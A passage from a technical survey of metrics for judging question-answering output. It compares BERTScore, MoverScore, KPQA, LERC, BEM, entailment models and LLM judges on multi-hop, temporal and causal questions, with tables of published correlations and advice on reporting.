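| QRelScore | 0.428 | 0.294 | 0.844 | 0.546 |
| RQUGE | – | 0.551 | – | 0.715 |

In both studies, BERTScore and MoverScore correlate with relevance at about 0.3. The results differ for QRelScore, which did slightly worse than BERTScore in the RQUGE study. In both papers, the researchers' own metric performed best. RQUGE's lead was large, but its question-answering model had trained on SQuAD and Natural Questions, and the lead was smaller on MS MARCO.

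The AUC values conflict. An AUC of 0.180 means that MoverScore gave the altered question a higher score than the paraphrase in about four out of five comparisons, while 0.751 means that it gave the paraphrase the higher score in about three out of four. The lower figures are easier to explain, since Chen and Eger also found that MoverScore often gave a faulty near-copy a higher score than a correct paraphrase. It is harder to explain how BLEU-4, which only counts shared word sequences, reached 0.698 in the QRelScore study when it got 0.239 in the RQUGE study. Part of the difference may come from the paraphrases. Mohammadshahi and colleagues produced some of theirs with a model trained to paraphrase, while Wang and colleagues used only back-translation, which may stay closer to the original wording.

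Mohammadshahi and colleagues also used RQUGE to choose the best of several generated questions. People rated the chosen questions about 7% higher than the generator's first choices, but the average scores from the other metrics fell. For the reference "Where did Harold II die?", BERTScore gave 0.7 to a question about when he was killed and 0.5 to one that correctly asked where.

Ji, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *QAScore*, use a similar idea without a separate answering model. A good question should make the answer easier to predict, so they give RoBERTa the passage, the question and the expected answer with one word hidden, and record the log-probability of the hidden word. QAScore is the sum of these log-probabilities over all the words of the answer.

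A test of QAScore on HotpotQA compared average scores for whole systems with crowdworkers' ratings. The Pearson correlation was 0.864 for QAScore and 0.761 for BERTScore, and the Spearman correlations were 0.827 and 0.430, respectively. These correlations are for whole systems, so they aren't comparable with the other two studies' figures, which are for single questions.

The comparison also slightly favors QAScore. It covers eleven systems for QAScore, including the human question writers, but only ten for BERTScore, which needs the human questions as references. Without the human questions, QAScore's correlations, recalculated from the published averages, are 0.84 and 0.77, still well ahead of BERTScore in ranking. BERTScore put the top three systems in the right order, but it swapped a simple recurrent network, which people had ranked fourth, with GPT-2, which they had ranked last.

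### Bridge entities

The passage containing the answer to a multi-hop question may have almost nothing in common with the question. An example is "Where was the owner of the bakery born?" with these three passages. The scores use the same made-up cosines as before, with equal weight on the content words and none on words such as "the" and "was".

| Passage | BERTScore recall | Mover distance |
|---|---|---|
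| The owner sold the bakery. | 0.767 | 0.576 |
| Mara owned the bakery. | 0.717 | 0.681 |
| Mara is a native of Porto. | 0.533 | 0.941 |

The passage about Porto contains the answer but none of the question's content words, and it has the worst score on both measures. The passage with the best score does not help answer the question. A system that kept only the two best-scoring passages would discard the answer.

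Mara is the bridge entity here. She links the two facts, but the question doesn't name her. Better embeddings can't fully solve this, because nothing in the question points to Mara. Her name becomes useful only after someone has read that she owned the bakery. If the question then becomes "Where was Mara born?", recall rises to 0.875 for the Porto passage and drops to 0.40 for the passage about the sale.

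In *Cognitive Graph for Multi-Hop Reading Comprehension at Scale*, Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2019) built a system that reads a paragraph, picks out names that may lead further, fetches the paragraphs about them and repeats the process. They point out that a paragraph several steps away from the question may share few words and little meaning with the question. In March 2019 their system led the HotpotQA rankings for searching all of Wikipedia. Its combined F1 for answers and supporting sentences was 34.9, against 23.6 for the next best system.

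*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) describes a HotpotQA question that asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve in the Congo was set up to protect. The animal is the bonobo, and the answer, "pygmy chimpanzee", is in a paragraph about bonobos that doesn't mention the reserve. The paper's search program, which matched words and word pairs, missed this paragraph because the question contains no term for bonobos. Comparing embeddings might work somewhat better, since "animal" is related to "ape" and "former name" to "formerly called", but it would also raise the scores of thousands of other paragraphs about animals.

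Such misses lead to worse answers. A model given 500 paragraphs from this kind of search had an F1 of 39.1. Adding the two paragraphs the question was written for raised its F1 to 53.1.

### Why separate passage scores can't show sufficiency

Suppose that a metric did give every passage a sensible relevance score. One might then hope to find out whether a set of passages is sufficient, meaning that it contains everything needed for an answer, by adding up the scores. That can't work in general, as four ways of pairing passages for the same question show:

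| Who owned the bakery | Who was born where | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Mara owned the bakery. | Mara is a native of Porto. | yes |
| Mara owned the bakery. | Tom is a native of Leeds. | no |
| Tom owned the bakery. | Tom is a native of Leeds. | yes |
| Tom owned the bakery. | Mara is a native of Porto. | no |

If Mara owned the bakery, the Porto passage completes the set and the Leeds passage doesn't, so the Porto passage needs the higher score. If Tom owned it, the Leeds passage needs the higher score. These conditions can't both hold, because each passage has only one score for the question, regardless of which passage it is paired with. The same argument rules out averages, products, the highest score, the lowest score and any other combined score that never falls when one passage's score rises. It also applies to scores from a person who reads each passage alone.

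Adding up scores also rewards repetition. In the example above, two copies of "Mara owned the bakery" have a total recall of 1.43, while one copy and the Porto passage have a total of 1.25, even though only the second pair answers the question.

Joining the passages into one text before scoring doesn't help BERTScore or MoverScore much. Neither Mara nor Tom appears in the question, so with the made-up cosines all four pairs have the same recall (0.85) and the same mover distance. Contextual embeddings might change a little when a name occurs twice, but neither formula includes a check that the owner and the native of Porto are the same person.

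*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) found that models answered scientific multi-hop questions correctly more often when more of the reasoning steps were covered. A step counted as covered if a key name or relation for it appeared in the retrieved text or partial answers. The study also measured support, the share of sentences in the partial answers that the retrieved text backed up. When support was low, models answered 30.6% of questions correctly with low coverage and 66.7% with high coverage. When support was high, the figures were 66.5% and 85.9%.

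The study's claim that coverage is a prerequisite is too strong, because good support with low coverage did about as well as high coverage with poor support. Easy questions may also produce high values on both measures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, though it does show that coverage and support are different.

Recent work therefore tends to break the question into parts or to judge the whole set of passages at once. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) has a language model check, for each part of a question, whether the passages contain the specific fact needed. For example, if the question requires Trey Parker's birthplace, a passage that names him as one of the creators of *South Park* but doesn't say where he was born should fail the check. Word matching would still give the passage credit for containing his name. *IterCOMP*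 (2026), a method for shortening the text a model has to read, uses a language model to decide whether the evidence is enough and, if not, what is missing.

*Knowing What's Missing* (2025) found that language models correctly notice a missing factual link, such as the location of a company's headquarters, but struggle to judge sufficiency when the answer requires inference. One of the prompts that Joren and colleagues published for judging sufficiency swaps the definitions of "sufficient" and "insufficient", so it needs correcting before reuse.

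### Multi-hop questions that need only one step

Results on a multi-hop dataset may be a poor measure of multi-hop reasoning. In its standard form, HotpotQA provides ten paragraphs per question. Crowdworkers wrote the question from two of them, and the other eight are distractors chosen for their similarity to the question. Min and colleagues trained a BERT model that reads each paragraph separately and so can't combine facts from two of them. Its F1 was 67.1, close to the 69.8 of the best system at the time.

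People can also answer many multi-hop questions without seeing every necessary paragraph. Graduate students answered 200 bridge questions, in which an entity links the two necessary paragraphs. Their F1 was 87.4 when they saw all ten paragraphs. A different group, who saw the paragraph with the answer and the distractors but not the other necessary paragraph, scored 82.1.

Min and colleagues then examined 100 bridge questions to find out why. Only 27 required more than one step. In 35 cases the distractors were too weak, as in the bonobo question, where only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal. In another 26, part of the question was enough to identify the answer. Eight questions had only one step to begin with, and four had faulty or ambiguous answers. Questions that compare two things, such as which of two writers was born first, more often needed both paragraphs.

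Better distractors helped only partly. Paragraphs selected to mislead the model lowered its F1 from 67.1 to 46.8, but retraining on such paragraphs raised it to 60.1.

A correct answer does not prove that the passages were sufficient, since a reader may have found it by ruling out the alternatives. The HotpotQA results for BERTScore, MoverScore, QRelScore and QAScore are weaker evidence about multi-hop questions than the dataset's name suggests. Programs rather than crowdworkers wrote the questions in those tests, and nobody reports how many of them needed two steps.

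Builders of newer datasets try to filter out multi-hop questions that a single passage can answer. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) describes a program that checks whether each passage alone is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. If any passage is, the program rejects the question and has the model revise it.

### Scores for chains of reasoning

Researchers have also used BERTScore to judge the steps a system writes out to reach its answer. In *Leveraging Structured Information for Explainable Multi-hop Question Answering and Reasoning*, Li and Du (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer 100 multi-hop questions based on Wikipedia. They compared its reasoning chains with ones they had written themselves, and two people judged whether each chain was factual and faithful to the passages. The Spearman correlation with these judgments was about 0.24 for BERTScore and 0.32 for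 ROUGE.

This agreement is weak, although Li and Du call it moderate. One reason may be that a faulty chain can be correct for most of its length. In one of their examples, the question is who the paternal grandfather of Princess Anne of Orléans was, and one chain went a step too far back, to Louis Philippe I. Such a chain can contain every sentence of the correct one, so its recall would hardly drop. Between 81% and 88% of the chains were correct, depending on the method, so the correlations also depend on a small number of incorrect ones.

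In *ROSCOE*, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested BERTScore without a reference chain by comparing each reasoning chain with the passage and question. They used Somers' D to measure agreement between the scores and experts' error labels. For a yes-or-no label, Somers' D equals 2 × AUC − 1, so 0 corresponds to guessing.

| Dataset | BERTScore, Somers' D | Equivalent AUC | Best ROSCOE score, Somers' D |
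|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 0.590 | 0.80 | 0.799 |
| DROP | 0.275 | 0.64 | 0.824 |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 0.235 | 0.62 | 0.638 |
| SemEval-2018 | −0.295 | 0.35 | 0.535 |
| CosmosQA | −0.420 | 0.29 | 0.658 |

These values make every metric look better than it is, because Golovneva and colleagues report the highest significant correlation across several types of error. Even so, BERTScore's correlations are negative on the two datasets about everyday events, which means that chains with the error tended to score higher. This is probably because such questions require common knowledge that isn't in the passage. A good chain has to state this knowledge, so its wording is less similar to the passage than that of a chain that merely repeats it.

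ROSCOE is a set of metrics, so it had more chances to reach a high value. Some of its metrics check for contradictions between steps or for repeated steps, which a single comparison of two whole texts can't detect. Golovneva and colleagues also found that a cut-off suited to one dataset could be useless on another. For one of their metrics, a cut-off that separated good from damaged chains in one dataset would have marked nearly every chain in a second dataset as damaged.

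### Retrieval that requires reasoning

Bridge entities are one case of a wider problem, in which inference rather than similarity connects a question with its evidence. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews searches of this kind. For example, whether boiled seawater is drinkable depends on what happens to dissolved salt when water boils, and a text that explains this may mention neither the sea nor drinking. The survey distinguishes several kinds of reasoning, including calculations with times and durations, and causal reasoning, where the question describes a symptom and the document explains its cause.

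The main test collection is BRIGHT, with 1,384 questions. For much of it, annotators took posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and counted web pages as relevant if good answers relied on them. They then searched for other pages on the same topic that didn't help answer the post, so that similarity of topic would be a poor guide to relevance.

These studies do not compare BERTScore or MoverScore, but many of the search systems they cover also rank texts by the cosine similarity of embeddings. *DIVER* (2025), the best system on BRIGHT when it appeared in August 2025, scored 46.8 out of 100 on nDCG@10, which rewards a system for placing relevant passages near the top of its first ten results. With the questions in their original wording, the figure was 31.9. In the full system, a language model first expands the question with explicit reasoning and with evidence from documents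 already found. This probably works because it adds the missing connection to the relevant passage to the question, where a similarity score can use it.

The usual measures of search quality can hide the difference between relevance and sufficiency. Wei and colleagues note that two systems can have similar nDCG scores and still find quite different material. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this with BRIGHT-Pro, presented in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*. Experts divided each of 739 questions into the points that a good answer has to cover, 3.7 on average, and rated their importance. They then collected passages for each point.

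One of the resulting measures adds up the importance of the points the retrieved passages cover. If three points have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, five passages about the first point score 0.5, while one passage on each point scores 1. The main measure, a variant of nDCG, also gives less credit for each further passage on a point already covered. Both measures avoid rewarding repetition, but they need an expert to identify the points.

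Zhao, Wei and colleagues also tested search programs as tools for a language model that could search several times. BM25, a long-established word-matching formula, did poorly with only the original question. It became competitive when the model could write follow-up searches, because these used words closer to those in the documents. In the example above, replacing "the owner of the bakery" with "Mara" similarly allows even plain word matching to find the passage about Porto.

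## Measures that take the question and passage into account

Overlap metrics compare two answers without using the question or the passage, and they usually spread the score over all the words. Researchers have tried giving more weight to the words that answer the question, training a model on human scores, testing whether the candidate implies the reference, and having a large language model grade the answer. Only some of these measures use the passage, and using it rarely improves them much.

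### Weighting the words that answer the question

*KPQA* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about how many steps a hypothesis test involves. The reference answer is "Four steps are involved in a hypothesis test", and the candidate answer has "seven" instead of "four". Seven of the candidate's nine words are in the reference, so its BLEU-1 score is 0.778, but people rated it 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1.

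KPQA, short for "keyphrase predictor for question answering", is a BERT classifier that reads the question with an answer and estimates how likely each word is to belong to the short answer. Lee and colleagues trained it on SQuAD, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, which already mark the short answers. The classifier reads the reference and the candidate separately, each with the question, and its estimates become weights. With u for the weights of the reference words and w for those of the candidate words, BERTScore becomes

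R = Σᵢ uᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ) / Σᵢ uᵢ

P = Σⱼ wⱼ maxᵢ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ) / Σⱼ wⱼ

F = 2PR / (P + R).

KPQA weighting uses the same formula as idf weighting, but its weights depend on the question rather than on how rare a word is. The weights can also be used in BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L, and in the example they lower BLEU-1 from 0.778 to 0.057.

Lee and colleagues collected human scores for 1,000 answers from MS MARCO and 1,000 from AVSD, a dataset of questions about videos. They also used the 2019 scores for NarrativeQA and SemEval. These are the Pearson correlations:

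| Dataset | BERTScore | BERTScore with KPQA | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-L with KPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 0.463 | 0.673 | 0.309 | 0.698 |
| AVSD | 0.658 | 0.729 | 0.585 | 0.712 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.707 | 0.774 |
| SemEval | 0.630 | 0.741 | 0.566 | 0.742 |

The weights helped most on MS MARCO, which has the longest answers, and didn't help BERTScore on NarrativeQA. Lee and colleagues explain that NarrativeQA answers are often just the key phrase. That can't be the whole explanation, because SemEval answers are even shorter and the gain there was 0.11.

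With KPQA weights, ROUGE-L does about as well as BERTScore. A likely reason is that weighting increases the influence of the decisive word but doesn't change how well it matches. Suppose that "four" carries 90% of the weight in the hypothesis test example. With exact matching, recall falls from 7/8 to 0.10. With the made-up cosines used earlier (0.95 for the same word and 0.80 for close counterparts), it falls only from 0.93 to

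0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.815.

KPQA therefore can't rank some right answers above wrong ones, whatever weights it gives the words. For the reference "after Mara closed the bakery", the wrong answer "before Mara closed the bakery" always scores at least 0.80. The right answer "once his aunt had shut her shop" scores at most 0.80, because none of its words has a match that scores higher.

KPQA solves the problem of dilution, in which one decisive word has little effect on the score of a long answer. It also reduces the penalty for putting a right answer in a full sentence. But it doesn't use the passage, and opposites and numbers still match too well. Its classifier can also put the weight on the wrong words, which is a new source of error. When Lee and colleagues left MS MARCO out of the training data, the correlation on that dataset fell from 0.673 to 0.602. Of the 100 largest errors they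 examined, 51 were on questions about numbers, and in ten of these the classifier put more weight on a unit such as "million" or "years".

The question contributes little. A version of the classifier that reads only the answer raised BERTScore's correlation on MS MARCO from 0.463 to 0.657, and adding the question raised it by only another 0.016. Apparently one can often tell which words of an answer sentence matter without knowing the question.

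### LERC and the value of the passage

LERC, which Chen and colleagues trained on *MOCHA*, scores a candidate answer without matching words. BERT takes the passage, question, reference and candidate as a single input, and a final layer turns its output into a score. Training minimizes the squared difference between this score and the human one. Before training on *MOCHA*, they trained BERT on four multiple-choice datasets to predict which of two answers to a question is right, or whether both are.

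*MOCHA* tests LERC on each of its six datasets after training it on the other five. The correlation with human scores averaged 0.751 on the test sets, compared with 0.450 for BERTScore. Training LERC on all six datasets, which adds human scores from the dataset being tested, raised the average on the validation sets from 0.755 to 0.816.

Chen and colleagues also trained versions of LERC on fewer inputs. The figures are average correlations on the validation sets, where BERTScore averaged 0.396.

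| Input | Multiple-choice training | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reference only | no | 0.081 |
| Candidate only | no | 0.093 |
| Reference and candidate | no | 0.742 |
| Reference, candidate and question | no | 0.723 |
| All four texts | no | 0.726 |
| All four texts (LERC) | yes | 0.755 |

The version of LERC given only the reference and the candidate did slightly better than the one given all four texts. BERTScore uses the same two texts, so almost all of LERC's advantage over it comes from learning how people judge answers. The full LERC, which adds multiple-choice training, did best at 0.755. But Chen and colleagues don't report a two-text version with that training, so this result isn't evidence that LERC makes good use of the passage.

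This result counts against the claim that a metric needs the passage to agree well with people. It doesn't contradict the argument that some answers can't be judged without the passage, because rare cases barely affect an average correlation. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models of the time produced few answers whose scoring depends on the passage, so LERC may have learned to ignore the passage. In nine of the 40 largest errors they examined, LERC failed to use it. One reference was "Pablo", and the candidate identified Pablo by a description from the passage instead of by name. People rated the candidate 4.6 out of 5, but LERC scored it 1.0.

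To score answers like this one reliably, a metric would probably need more training examples that depend on the passage.

### BEM as a trained equivalence classifier

BEM (BERT matching) is the classifier that Bulian and colleagues trained on their ratings of SQuAD answers. It takes the candidate, the reference and the question as input and estimates the probability that the candidate can replace the reference. They left out the passage because adding it lowered accuracy.

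BEM agreed with the raters on 89.7% of the test examples. With cut-offs chosen on the training data, token F1 agreed on 82.9%, LERC on 80.7% and BERTScore on 70.9%. LERC was trained mostly on freely written answers, and on spans from SQuAD it did slightly worse than token F1, which only counts shared words. Trained metrics in general may be less reliable on answers unlike those in their training data.

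BEM performed better on a different dataset, NQ-open. Bulian and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and agreed with BEM on 87% of them. BEM also depends less than F1 on how many references a question has. Using one reference instead of all of them lowered the systems' BEM scores by about 4 points and their F1 scores by 7.5.

Unlike an overlap metric, BEM can take the question into account and distinguish an improvement from an omission. But it can't check an answer against the passage, which causes a new problem with models that write their own answers. Bulian and colleagues found that BEM generally accepts answers with extra details, such as a middle name or a more exact date, even if the answering model made them up.

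BEM did badly on temporal questions. Schumacher and colleagues used it to score several models' answers to questions about dated events, and found that the scores followed an answer's length more than its meaning. A model's average score never fell below 0.6, even when nearly all its answers were wrong. The table shows two models that the researchers had trained on passages containing the answer. "Accuracy" is the share of answers that contain the reference answer.

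| Model | Passage given | Accuracy | BEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | relevant | 0.807 | 0.955 |
| Llama 3 8B | irrelevant | 0.013 | 0.692 |
| Mistral 7B | relevant | 0.832 | 0.779 |
| Mistral 7B | none | 0.226 | 0.788 |

Mistral's BEM score was slightly higher without a passage, although it gave far fewer right answers. Schumacher and colleagues don't name the dataset for the BEM scores, but the pattern of scores suggests it is the one they used for accuracy. Mistral's F1 with relevant passages was only 0.379, so its answers were probably longer than the SQuAD spans in BEM's training data. An average BEM score is also not the share of right answers, because it averages probabilities, and a classifier can put many answers on the right side of a cut-off even if its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

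Models that read both answers together can also give different scores depending on the order of the answers. When Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus tested Risch and colleagues' semantic answer similarity model, it gave "11" and "eleven" a score of 0.09 in one order and 0.89 in the other.

### Testing whether the candidate implies the reference

An entailment model estimates whether one text implies another. In *Revisiting NLI*, Balamurali and Cheng (2025) used an existing entailment model, without training it on answers, to estimate the probability that the question and candidate answer together imply the question and reference answer together. This probability is the candidate's score.

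Unlike BERTScore, entailment is not symmetric. "Infrequent rain" implies "rain" but not the reverse, so a good entailment model should reject "rain" when the reference is "infrequent rain". In Chen and Eger's tests, an entailment-based metric also preferred a correct paraphrase to a faulty near-copy more than 90% of the time.

In a second version, Balamurali and Cheng added a flag L, which is 1 if the reference appears word for word in the candidate and 0 otherwise. With E for the entailment probability,

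z = b + w₁E + w₂L

probability that the answer is right = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

They set the weights using 5,000 questions from HotpotQA. (The published formula has no constant b. Without it, positive weights would give every answer a probability of at least 0.5, so every answer would pass.)

The measures were tested on 3,000 answers by five language models to questions from SQuAD, HotpotQA and three other datasets. Three people judged whether each answer matched the reference, and the majority decided. The Matthews correlation in the table measures how well yes-or-no labels agree, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

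| Measure | Accuracy | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 28.5% | 0.07 |
| BERTScore | 48.8% | 0.25 |
| BEM | 82.3% | 0.55 |
| Entailment | 83.6% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 83.6% | 0.64 |
| Entailment with the flag | 84.5% | 0.66 |

The entailment model did as well as GPT-4o with a small fraction of the computation. The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 89.9% for both, which doesn't match its results table. Token F1's figures imply that about 73% of the answers were right. The accuracies look less impressive given that accepting every answer would have scored the same 73%.

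BERTScore's figure is not a fair measure of its ability, because Balamurali and Cheng counted every answer scoring above 0.5 as right instead of choosing a suitable cut-off. Their results for BLEURT, another trained metric, are within 0.01 points of BERTScore's. They attribute this to the cut-off, but two different metrics are unlikely to agree on almost all of 3,000 answers, so one of the rows may contain a mistake.

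Entailment covers only the first of Bulian and colleagues' two conditions for equivalence, that the candidate contain the information in the reference. "A flood and a fire ruined the ovens" implies "a flood ruined the ovens", so the first answer can pass despite the invented fire. The flag shares a weakness of word matching, because "it was not tip B" contains "tip B". The model doesn't read the passage, so it can't identify the "two men" as the drug dealers. Balamurali and Cheng acknowledge that their method misses subtleties in partly correct and multi-step answers.

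### Large language models as judges

An LLM judge grades a candidate answer using a prompt that contains instructions, the question, the candidate and usually the reference answer. In 2023, Ehsan Kamalloo and others were among the first to propose this for question answering, when models had begun to give correct answers in too many forms for exact match or F1 to score reliably.

*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM judges on four reading comprehension datasets: Quoref, DROP and the multi-hop HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Eight models answered the questions, and people marked 1,288 of the answers as right or wrong. The average correlation with the human marks was 0.847 for Qwen 2.5 72B as judge, 0.750 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.653 for Mistral 7B. It was 0.220 for exact match and 0.404 for F1, and F1 reached 0.451 with the best cut-off tried.

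Once again, the passage didn't help. Leaving it out of the prompt raised Qwen's correlation to 0.909, and the other two judges also improved. Ho and colleagues suggest that comparing two short answers is simple enough without the passage. The examples in their standard prompt had no passages, so they may also have been a poor guide for cases that did.

A judge that relies on a reference can misjudge answers when the reference is wrong. Ho and colleagues drew 200 questions for human marking but excluded 39 because the reference was wrong. If that share is typical, errors in the references may distort results more than the choice among the better measures does.

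Later studies also found close agreement between judges and people:

- *ListQA* (2026), a test of questions whose answers are lists, compared an LLM judge with people on 3,313 list items. They agreed on 92.8%, and the judge agreed with people more often than a ROUGE cut-off did.
- *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Kappa between two people averaged 0.801, and 27 of the judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Another nine had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores but failed this stricter test. A judge that always gives one point too few, for instance, correlates perfectly with people while never agreeing with them.

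LLM judges recognize different wordings and can ignore harmless extra words, both of which overlap metrics do badly. But they make systematic errors. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, the judge agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge rejected a right answer, often because it wasn't specific enough. GPT-4o's accuracy was therefore 62.1% according to the judge and 72.0% according to people.

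Ho and colleagues' judge made the opposite error on questions about occupations, where its correlation with human judgments was only 0.352. When the reference answer was "actor", it accepted an answer that listed four more professions. Balamurali and Cheng also mention earlier findings that LLM judges can favor long answers.

Scores from different judges are not comparable. On Quoref, 57.9% of Mistral 7B's answers counted as right with Qwen as judge, 65.6% with a newer Mistral 7B and 80.5% with Llama. If a company updates or withdraws the model behind a judge, nobody can repeat the measurement.

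Ho and colleagues also tested whether models favor their own answers. They counted how often a judge accepted its own answer when all six other judges rejected it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and in less than 1% for three other models. They conclude that the models show no such bias. Llama's 5.8% is not negligible, but a small model that accepts too many answers in general would produce it too.

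### When the reference contradicts what the judge believes

A judge without a reference answer has to work out the answer from the question and passage, so it can misjudge answers to questions it couldn't answer itself. A reference should remove this problem, but only if the judge follows it.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing references with false ones. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for example, the new reference might be a random other person. The judge had to decide whether a candidate answer agreed with the reference provided. Half of the candidates did, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table gives accuracy on SciQ, which has science questions, and FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time.

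| Judge | SciQ, original | SciQ, replaced | FreshQA, original | FreshQA, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 96.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 98.1% | 69.7% |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 97.7% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 97.1% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 97.6% | 95.1% |

The judges' main error was rejecting candidates that matched the false reference. This problem almost disappeared when the new reference agreed with the judge's own answer, so the judges were able to do the task. Step-by-step reasoning, examples and more detailed instructions didn't solve the problem. Larger models weren't consistently better, but GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen did much better than the rest.

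Random replacements are an extreme test. GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell to 49.8% with them, but only to 77.1% with plausible false references. Ignoring a wrong reference can also be useful, given how many Ho and colleagues found. But in reading comprehension, an answer is right if it agrees with the passage, which may be fictional, out of date or deliberately altered. In those cases, a judge that relies on its own knowledge instead of the passage will mark right answers as wrong.

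It is unclear whether newer models still have this problem. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o sometimes rejected an answer that was right according to the text but false in reality. It warns that the problem may be worse in stronger models, because GPT-5.2's performance dropped the most of the models tested when its knowledge conflicted with a text. That drop occurred in a task that required answering from memory, so it is less direct evidence about grading than GPT-5's results above.

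### Temporal, causal and multi-hop answers

The evidence is best for multi-hop questions, because two of Ho and colleagues' four datasets consist of them. The choice of measure can change which model scores higher on these questions. On HotpotQA, Qwen 2 7B had an F1 of 56.9 and Mixtral 8x7B only 26.1, but by the Qwen judge's ratings Mixtral was slightly better, with 84.6% of its answers correct against 82.4%. Mixtral's F1 was probably low because it gave many correct answers in full sentences. Balamurali and Cheng also found that entailment did especially well on HotpotQA, although they had used other questions from that dataset to set the weights.

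These results concern only the final answer. None of the measures checks whether the model combined the facts correctly, and many HotpotQA questions don't require combining them.

Ho and colleagues report a perfect correlation between the Qwen judge's and people's judgments of answers that are dates, but they used only 16 answers, probably eight to each of two questions. In one case, the passage gave the start date of a siege-like takeover and said it lasted until Sunday. A model worked out that it had ended on 30 April, and the judge correctly accepted its long explanation. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how the judge handles answers that reverse the order of two events. The FreshQA results suggest that judges with outdated knowledge are also likely to have trouble with questions whose answers have changed.

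There is even less evidence on causal questions. Ho and colleagues sort questions into eight types and Lee and colleagues' KPQA study uses five, but neither study has a type for causes. One of LERC's largest errors was on a question about what might be true if some freight trains hadn't caused a delay. The reference answer was that the travelers wouldn't have missed their connection. The candidate, "they couldn't help noticing their connection", makes no sense as an answer, and people gave it 1 out of 5, while LERC gave it 4.2.

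Anyone who needs to score such answers should therefore test the measure on them first. Minimal pairs like those in *MOCHA* are an easy way to do this. For each question, the tester writes a correct paraphrase of the reference and a near-copy that replaces "after" with "before" or swaps cause and effect, then counts how often the measure scores the paraphrase higher.

### When to use BERTScore, and how to report it

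BERTScore is still a reasonable choice for comparing systems whose answers are full sentences of similar length, when wrong answers usually differ from the reference in content and not just in a word or two. It takes little compute and, with a fixed model, gives the same result every time, which helps in tracking a system during development. It is a poor choice for judging individual answers as right or wrong, and for answers that depend on a label, number, date or the order of events. Exact match, an entailment model or an LLM judge is usually better in those cases.

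The settings can matter more than the choice of metric. BERTScore's Spearman correlation with human scores on SemEval was 0.406 in the 2019 study of NarrativeQA and SemEval, but 0.602 in Lee and colleagues' KPQA study, which used the same human scores. Their figures for BLEU-1, ROUGE-L and METEOR are within 0.01 of the earlier ones, so the difference must come from how they ran BERTScore. Changing the encoder made a similarly large difference in Risch and colleagues' tests.

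A paper should therefore state the language model, the layer, whether it used idf, and whether it rescaled the scores. BERTScore's software produces a code that contains most of this information. Chen and colleagues include theirs in the *MOCHA* paper, and the code also lists the software versions. Reporting precision and recall separately, along with the average length of each system's answers, helps readers see whether a difference in scores is mostly due to length. The average score for randomly paired questions and answers shows how much of a high score is the baseline.

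If the score is used to separate right from wrong answers, the cut-off should be chosen using labeled answers outside the test set. A cut-off of 0.5 has no special meaning for BERTScore.

Researchers who use an LLM judge similarly need to report the exact model version, the full prompt, and whether the judge saw the reference and the passage. They can save money by using the judge only for answers that aren't exact matches, since Ho and colleagues found that this made little difference to the results.

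Any of these measures should also be checked against human judgments on the data being evaluated. With 200 labeled answers and 90% agreement, the margin of error is about four percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious problem. The check should report wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately, as *Beyond Case Law* does. In that study, the system's measured accuracy was off by ten points despite 88.3% agreement.
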